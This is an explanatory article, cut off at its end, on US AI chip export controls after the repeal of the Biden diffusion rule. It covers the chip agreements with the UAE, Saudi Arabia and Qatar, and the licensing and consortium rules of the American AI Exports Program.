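# Donald Trump's "American AI stack" export order and the Gulf chip deals

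## How the US licenses AI chip exports, and the repeal of Biden's diffusion rule

Between May and July 2025, the Trump administration took three actions that changed how American artificial intelligence (AI) reaches foreign buyers. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, which was meant to require licenses for AI chip exports worldwide and cap sales to most countries. That month the Trump administration also announced large chip and data-center agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On July 23, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directs the government to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.

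Officials presented all this as a way to keep the world building on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" in place of Biden's rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The July order also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts. It promotes sales but does not license them. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the order hardly mentions export controls. Older law therefore still determines whether a foreign buyer can get American AI chips.

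### Chips, licenses and Country Groups

Governments control chips because chips are the part of AI they can most easily count and stop. Training or running a large model takes thousands of specialized processors that someone has to ship, while a trained model is only a file. The US government worries that these processors make possible more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, the dangers listed in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

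The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports and assigns most of the work to the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, decides on license applications and pursues violations. The same rules can cover chips made in foreign factories with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

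An exporter first finds the product on the BIS list, then checks the destination, the buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent company and the intended use. Any of these can trigger a license requirement. BIS reviews each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, so a license requirement is not the same as a ban. BIS can change that policy without removing the requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still had to apply, but approval became more likely. A license exception is a standing permission that lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying.

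BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which set how strictly it treats exports to them. Group A:5 holds some of the most favored countries. The D groups cover specific concerns, including national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), and missile technology (D:4). D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in the generally favorable Group B but also in D:3 and D:4, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Because BIS had tied its chip controls to these existing lists, whether a buyer in Abu Dhabi needed a license for an Nvidia server depended on a listing for missile technology.

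### What the diffusion rule would have done

BIS issued the diffusion rule a week before Biden left office. According to the preamble, copied in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, and some security requirements for data centers had a later deadline in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the text of the amendments in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

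The starting point was a license requirement for the most powerful chips to every destination in the world. BIS then softened or hardened it by country. Lawyers soon spoke of three tiers, a word that makes the scheme easier to follow:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could receive chips there under a license exception, after signing a certification.
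- **Tier 3** was Macau and the D:5 countries. Applications faced a presumption of denial.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both here, since neither appears among the allies or on the tier 3 list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

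For a tier 2 country, BIS would presume approval of license applications until licensed chips reached a national cap, then refuse further applications. The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 through 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The speed excludes gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised figure.

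Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of the period, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without sparsity. Its rating is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the cap works out at

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips.

That agrees with the Biden administration's figure of 50,000 advanced chips per country, in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NVIDIA puts 256 linked H100s at a billion billion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which works out to a rating of about 15,600 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives a rating of 7,912, which would double the number of chips allowed, because it mistakenly treats 989 as the figure with sparsity and halves it. Because BIS set the cap in processing power, it would have allowed fewer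 chips as they became faster.

Fifty thousand chips is not many for a country that wants to host AI for its region. But BIS planned to count only chips shipped under individual licenses toward the cap, and the rule gave countries several other ways to get more. A government that gave Washington assurances about security could have its cap doubled, and small purchases needed no license. Countries could get the most additional chips through data-center operators that BIS had vetted in advance, called "validated end-users".

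A vetted company from a tier 1 country could build almost anywhere outside tier 3 if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A vetted cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in the UAE, more than the UAE's national cap.

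Companies from tier 2 countries could also apply, one country at a time, for an allowance that grew each quarter and did not count against the national cap.

| Allowance | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One tier 2 country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| The same country after government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| One buyer's small purchases in a year, no license | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
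| One vetted national operator, mid-2025 | 949,500,000 | about 60,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

So a company like G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, could in principle have ended up with six times its country's cap. To qualify for the status, an operator had to have no ties to militaries and intelligence services of concern to Washington, remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, vet its staff, guard its buildings around the clock and report its chip holdings twice a year. A tier 2 operator's government also had to reach an arrangement with the United States. Approval would probably have been the binding limit for a large Gulf buyer, with the 50,000 cap mattering mainly to buyers who never got approved.

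The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. BIS created a new controlled category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporting them to any country required a license, with a presumption of denial for users based outside tier 1. Published weights were exempt. So was any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. Vetted operators needed permission to train a controlled model outside tier 1, but they could let customers anywhere in their markets use a finished one.

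### The case for the caps, and the complaints

Biden's officials defended the rule on security and industrial grounds. Its preamble relies heavily on American intelligence agencies' warnings that advanced models could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying the rule would keep the most advanced technology "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries".

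The industrial argument was about where data centers are built. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observed that they tend to go where power is cheap, permits are easy to get and subsidies are generous, and that the governments offering these may not be reliably aligned with Washington or well insulated from Beijing. The Gulf fits that description closely. The rule therefore set percentage limits on vetted companies, serving a goal that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

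Chip companies, cloud providers, and American partners and allies protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The capped tier included even Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Switzerland. The Trump administration took up the partners' complaint and said that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations.

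It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", which is hard to dispute. The published document is more than 48,000 words long. An exporter had to attach a purchase order to each application, calculate the processing power bound for each country separately, and generally use the license within one year instead of the usual four. Even the CSIS paper, which took the rule's purposes seriously, called the framework "sweeping" and "interventionist".

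Commerce's larger claim was that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", while the Biden administration hoped the caps would push governments into security agreements. Neither expectation was tested, because the rule was repealed before the system was put into operation.

### May 2025: a rule on the books that nobody enforced

Two days before companies had to comply, Kessler told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce the diffusion rule. Commerce promised to repeal it formally and replace it with a simpler one. One version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated." Commerce later told GAO that it had only initiated the rescission, and the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

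Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One warned that companies using advanced Chinese chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line, could be violating US export law even outside China, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology without a license. The law forbids dealing in goods that one knows are involved in an export violation.

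A policy statement on training AI models for Chinese and other D:5 parties drew on catch-all controls. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that these controls depend on what a supplier knows about the end use and can apply even where the item and destination would otherwise need no license. A company that knew its chips would train a model for weapons or military intelligence could need a license for that reason alone.

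The remaining document listed signs of diversion, which occurs when a legally exported chip goes to a buyer or country that BIS has not approved. None of the three documents limited how many chips a country could buy. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes them as a shift from broad licensing to self-policing by the industry.

### What stayed in force, and why the Gulf still needed licenses

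BIS had controlled AI chip exports since October 2022, and it continued to require licenses after the repeal. The July 2026 Federal Register rule on the UAE sets out these requirements most clearly. Exports needed a license if they were going to a destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that destination was also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6. Exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also needed a license, wherever those companies operated.

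For Poland or Switzerland, this removed both the license requirement and the cap, but for the Gulf it removed only the cap. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4 in May 2025, so every large shipment of advanced AI chips to either country still needed BIS's permission, including those under the agreements Trump announced that month. (The UAE moved to A:5 in July 2026, with license-free access for approved recipients only.) The change gave the administration more freedom than it gave the buyers. Under Biden's rule, Riyadh would have known from a published number how much it could expect, whereas afterwards the quantity depended on what American officials agreed to license.

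The license requirement for Chinese companies abroad caused more confusion. BIS introduced it in November 2023 to stop Chinese firms from avoiding the controls by taking delivery at a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The diffusion rule then moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its own worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that worldwide requirement, exporters were unsure whether the older control still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

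BIS answered a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, because it predated the diffusion rule. Data centers that already held such chips could keep using them until further notice.

Sources disagree about whether there was a gap in the meantime. *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments*, a news-agency report, said the administration had left one open for a year and cited an industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported through it. That estimate deserves caution because it comes from one anonymous person. Trump officials deny that any gap existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The written requirement never changed, which supports the officials on the law, but they are less convincing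 on enforcement. Less than three weeks before the guidance appeared, GAO had examined the May 2025 announcement for a different purpose and described it as a "blanket non-enforcement policy", with no exception for Chinese companies, and an exporter could easily have read it the same way.

### The formal repeal

The promised replacement did not arrive. BIS sent a rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that the policy only described how it would use its discretion. The diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review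 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

BIS removed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing the repeal, as one part of a new rule mainly about remote access to chips and the risk of diversion. The new rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which US agencies now use for AI under Executive Order 14434. The repeal ended the worldwide license requirement, the national caps, most of the license exceptions and the category for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the provision that applies American rules to foreign-made advanced chips wherever they are going.

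Nothing replaced the tiers. The regulations require licenses for D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations, much as they did before January 2025. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. No country has a published limit on the number of chips it may buy.

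## The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, from announcement to delivery

Trump toured the Gulf the same week the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. In Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, he and his hosts announced plans for some of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The first export licenses for the chips came months later.

### What the governments and companies announced in May 2025

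On May 15, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a 10-square-mile data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, wrote that the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved its computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers they approved. The location was part of the appeal because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

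The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. It is named after Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centers. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across all sectors. G42's own American expansion has been modest so far. For example, its cloud business, Core42, took 20 megawatts in a converted Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

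Saudi Arabia's announcements centered on Humain, a new state-backed AI company. Nvidia and Humain projected up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years, with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first order was for 18,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a collaboration with Humain worth up to $10 billion for another 500 megawatts over five years. By November 2025, AMD's commitment had grown to chips that could need up to 1 gigawatt of power by 2030, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

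### How the reported UAE allowance compares with Biden's cap

The Commerce Department's announcement did not specify how many chips the UAE could import. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, from 2025 through at least 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest.

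The diffusion rule's cap was about 50,000 H100s for all of 2025 through 2027, and fewer of anything newer. Nvidia rates each GB300 processor at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, nearly four times the H100's, and the cap works out at

790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200 chips.

G42's reported share over the same three years is 300,000 chips, which would be about 23 times that if all were GB300s. This comparison excludes the American companies' share because the diffusion rule gave vetted American operators a separate allowance.

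G42 might also have escaped the cap by winning vetted status itself, which would have allowed it the equivalent of about 84,000 GB300s by 2027. Its reported share is about three and a half times this more generous baseline. In a chronology of the UAE's dealings with the administration, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee gave a similar ratio, estimating that the repeal tripled or quadrupled the number of advanced chips allowed.

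### Why the licenses took months

American companies got the first licenses. Microsoft disclosed that it received permission in September 2025 to ship the UAE the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had approved some Nvidia sales to the UAE after the country presented concrete plans for matching investment in the United States.

G42 reportedly got nothing in that round. Its spokesperson argued in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips. Ownership was harder for the US government to concede. If Microsoft owns the chips in an Abu Dhabi data center, the government can hold an American company responsible for them. G42 answers to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and its past ties to China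 worried American officials.

Washington asked for control as well as money. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment in 2024 to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web. After the American and Emirati governments met that March, the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

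Slow approvals also carried a risk. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that China's progress in chips and cloud services might end the opportunity for Gulf partnerships before American institutions could adapt.

G42 and Humain got their first large approvals on November 19, 2025, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum in Washington. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's limit was about 2.7 times the processing power that Biden's rule would have allowed a capped country over three years.

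The authorization was still far less than the companies wanted. Earlier that day Humain had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and the authorization covered about 6% of them. Humain intends to put some of the 600,000 in the United States, where they need no export license, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* describes the American sites as an addition to the May plan. The authorization was large enough for Humain's first cluster of 18,000 chips, which it planned to launch with Elon Musk's company xAI.

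Both approvals depended on security and reporting requirements that BIS was still discussing with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals. The 70,000 chips were therefore not necessarily ready to ship.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced this case-by-case licensing with a standing arrangement for selected buyers in the UAE. It moved the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies.

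For most A:5 countries, membership means that ordinary buyers need no license for AI chips. BIS wrote an exception for the UAE. A license is still required unless the company receiving the chips and every end user are on a new list of approved entities. The Federal Register text puts three kinds of buyer on it:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defense ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
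- **G42 and Core42**, for advanced chips only.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The government agencies and American companies can also use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers various military and dual-use goods. It lets the American companies bring in thermal cameras to guard their data centers, for example.

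The rule sets no limit on quantity. While G42's approval lasts, the 35,000-chip authorization no longer limits its new orders. Any limit would have to come from the agreement between the two governments.

That approval lapses on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS authorizes them again. The rule doesn't define that phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). It could mean majority American ownership, an American headquarters, or something else. G42 seems to be preparing for majority American ownership. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

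MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company, got a weaker promise. BIS "intends to favorably review" chip and server license applications involving MGX. The law firm Steptoe notes that MGX is not on the approved list, so it still needs a license for each transaction.

Suppose four buyers each order the same servers, containing 1,000 GB300s, for a data center in the UAE:

| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
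|---|---|---|
| G42 | No, through April 6, 2027 | BIS has approved it for advanced chips |
| Oracle's Emirati subsidiary | No, and no expiry date | Oracle's approval extends to its subsidiaries |
| An Emirati firm that is not on the list | Yes | BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE despite the move to A:5 |
| A Chinese-owned firm in Dubai | Yes | It is not on the list, and its Chinese parent triggers a requirement anywhere in the world |

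G42 would lose the benefit if it bought the servers for an unlisted company to use. Even a listed buyer needs a license if a separate control covers the end use, such as weapons development. The unlisted Emirati firm can apply for an ordinary license or ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide on a listing request within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

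### Why the UAE got these terms

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, helped the UAE's case for American chips. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In the July rule, BIS credits the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the rule to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy.

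The war probably explains the rule's timing and military provisions better than it explains the access to chips. The rule also eased exports of military equipment, satellites and some drone technology, which matter directly to a country under missile attack. But BIS tied the chip provisions to the May 2025 agreement, which came nine months before the war.

Critics suspect that another reason was Emirati money in the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. On May 1, 2025, two weeks before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, one of World Liberty's founders announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency to complete a $2 billion investment in Binance, a crypto exchange. World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves behind that currency. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had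 agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Tahnoon controls G42 and chairs MGX, so he had an interest in both the crypto deals and the chips.

The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Trump has said his sons handle the business. The public evidence that money was traded for chips consists of the timing and the overlap in the people involved. No published document shows that the payments changed a licensing decision, and the administration had other reasons to favor the UAE, including investment, the war and sales for American companies. But a trust run by the president's children does not remove the family's financial interest, which is the main objection.

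### What the war did to Gulf data centers

In early March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centers. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned of a "prolonged" recovery. Its services in the area were still disrupted in September.

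In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that purported to show the site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Emirati officials have since been rethinking the campus. According to The Straits Times, they will probably build the first phase on the planned site, with added protection against air attack, and spread the rest across the country. They are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for military and other highly sensitive data. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. These details come from anonymous sources, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

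Spreading the project over several sites would lose some of the savings from sharing power plants, cooling and guards on the single huge campus originally planned. It might also give American inspectors more places to check.

### What had been approved and what was running by December 2026

Stargate UAE had not reached its first milestone by late October. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026, the target G42's partners had held since the spring or earlier. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the 5 gigawatts that the two presidents announced.

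Humain has put a small number of chips into service. On September 1, 2026, it launched an AI cloud with 1.1 megawatts in operation (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). Customers include the Saudi commerce ministry, which uses it for inspections and fraud detection. Humain reported that the cluster was more than 90% utilized, and the company planned to reach 35.1 megawatts by 2027.

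About 350 chips could run on 1.1 megawatts, based on a later Humain plan. In October the company announced up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 Nvidia chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The 350 chips would be 1% of the number Commerce authorized for Humain in November 2025. This estimate covers one cluster and is not a count of deliveries. Humain may have other chips in service or in storage, since it had also begun installing more than a thousand Qualcomm processors by March.

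By the same arithmetic, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold roughly 64,000 chips, nearly twice G42's November 2025 authorization. Filling that capacity would take either chips that American partners had licenses for or the license-free access that began in July, which may be why the July rule mattered to the UAE.

Humain's 84-megawatt plan is mostly a promise. Of the total, 50 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Deployment is due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) adds that the later systems will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. The plan's 27,000 chips may still exceed the 35,000 GB300 equivalents that Commerce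 has authorized, because a more powerful chip could count as more than one equivalent.

Buildings and power also lag behind the announcements. In March 2026, Humain expected facilities in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter with 100 megawatts each, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026). In September, the only operating capacity Humain reported for its AI cloud was 1.1 megawatts. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt had just begun building another 100 megawatts at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A 100-megawatt project in Riyadh was still out to tender in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

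Humain's financing reflects the same bottleneck. In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state infrastructure fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips using about 25 megawatts, while up to $373 million pays for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Humain still says it is on schedule for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. It is also more exposed to licensing decisions than G42, because Saudi Arabia has not moved to Country Group A:5. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to others in the region.

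On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000, and data centers that American companies operate in Qatar can receive up to 200,000. QAI's share is a third, compared with the fifth that Reuters reported for the UAE's G42. Commerce also published the total, which it had not done for the UAE in May 2025. The 300,000 total is a ceiling on future approvals, and the announcement gave no delivery dates.

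## The program to export complete packages of American AI

The United States negotiated its agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar one government at a time. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, created a program that works more like a catalog. American companies form teams, each team assembles everything a foreign customer would need to use AI, and the Commerce Department chooses which teams' offers American officials will promote abroad. Commerce designated the first 33 packages in November 2026. As of early December, no sale or federal loan was publicly known to have resulted from any of them.

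### What the order requires

Besides reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, the order seeks worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", in the words of the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Each proposal must cover five layers, which the program's page for applicants, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, describes in plainer terms than the order. Salesforce, the American business-software company, leads one of the chosen packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, gives most of its contents:

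| Layer | What belongs in it | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Data centers, chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | Hyperforce, its cloud system, on US infrastructure |
| Data pipelines | Tools to collect, clean, label and manage data | Informatica, for data governance |
| AI models | Large general models or specialized ones | Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models |
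| Security | Protection for the models, data and infrastructure | No product named by Stan |
| Applications | Products that put AI to a particular use | AI agents, through the Agentforce platform |

Salesforce is mostly selling software over the internet. If "US infrastructure" means data centers in the United States, a foreign ministry could buy all five layers without importing any chips. Another team might ship thousands of servers abroad. Both packages can count as full-stack exports because Commerce has promised to interpret the layers "expansively".

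The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The order provides no new money for the chosen packages, but it directs a group of agencies, chaired by the Secretary of State, to support them with existing financing tools. The Export-Import Bank can lend to a foreign buyer or guarantee a private bank's loan. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project, lend alongside others, guarantee credit or sell political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as war or government seizure. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for the technical assistance and feasibility studies a project needs before anyone will finance it.

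It also directs the State Department to identify foreign regulations and technical barriers that hold back American products, and to encourage partner countries to adopt rules that make it easier to deploy American AI.

The program doesn't change who needs an export license. Every proposal must comply with export controls, including the license requirement that BIS added for Malaysia and four other countries three days after Commerce announced the first packages. If a designated team sells a package to a Malaysian phone company that will own the chips, the seller needs a license. If an American member of the team keeps the chips in its own Malaysian data center and rents out computing time, the exporter can file reports instead of getting a license.

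### How a proposal moves through the April 2026 call

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm, set the entry rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers its package to many possible customers and can apply without a buyer.

Each team has an anchor member, which files the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main office in the United States and experience selling abroad. American subsidiaries of foreign companies don't qualify. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must also belong to the team. Teams have no minimum number of members, and one member can supply several layers, so a company as broad as Microsoft could in principle provide a whole package alone.

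**Hardware.** Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware layer's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. That can be difficult when Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. Take an invented package with $100 million of hardware: $70 million of AI servers with 30% US content, and $30 million of cooling and networking equipment with 90%. The American share is

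(0.30 × $70 million) + (0.90 × $30 million) = $48 million,

or 48%, just short of the threshold. It is hard to tell from the notice what would happen next. In one passage the hardware test is a requirement, with exceptions only under a provision for foreign companies. In another, a proposal that misses the threshold is "not automatically disqualified". Commerce may also ask the team to adjust its hardware.

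Americans must own and control at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package. An American company can still include a foreign open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, if it handles the deployment, adaptation, security and support. The notice excludes open models from countries of concern, so the company could include one from France's Mistral but not one from China's DeepSeek.

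The notice takes its category of "countries of concern" from the defense authorization law for 2026 and does not list the countries. No company based in such a country, or majority-owned from one, can be a member, subcontractor or local partner. The ban may not cover every component. Applicants must disclose hardware-layer products from such companies, including companies outside the team, which suggests that Commerce expects some proposals to include Chinese equipment and wants to judge it case by case.

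The Commerce Secretary decides whether a proposal that passes these tests serves the national interest. There is no limit on the number of packages and no scoring formula. Officials consider compliance with the rules, the order's goals, national security and cybersecurity, and decide how much weight to give each in every case. That lets them treat a package for Japan differently from one for Kazakhstan, but makes a refusal hard to predict or challenge. Rejected teams can revise and resubmit their proposals, according to the Department of Commerce's answers to applicants.

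### Two meanings of "national champion"

As an exception, Commerce can allow a foreign company to be the main hardware supplier or provide the models if the Secretary finds that this serves American interests. The notice calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises". They can have this role only in packages for their home countries, so Mistral could supply its closed models to a package for France but not to one for Germany.

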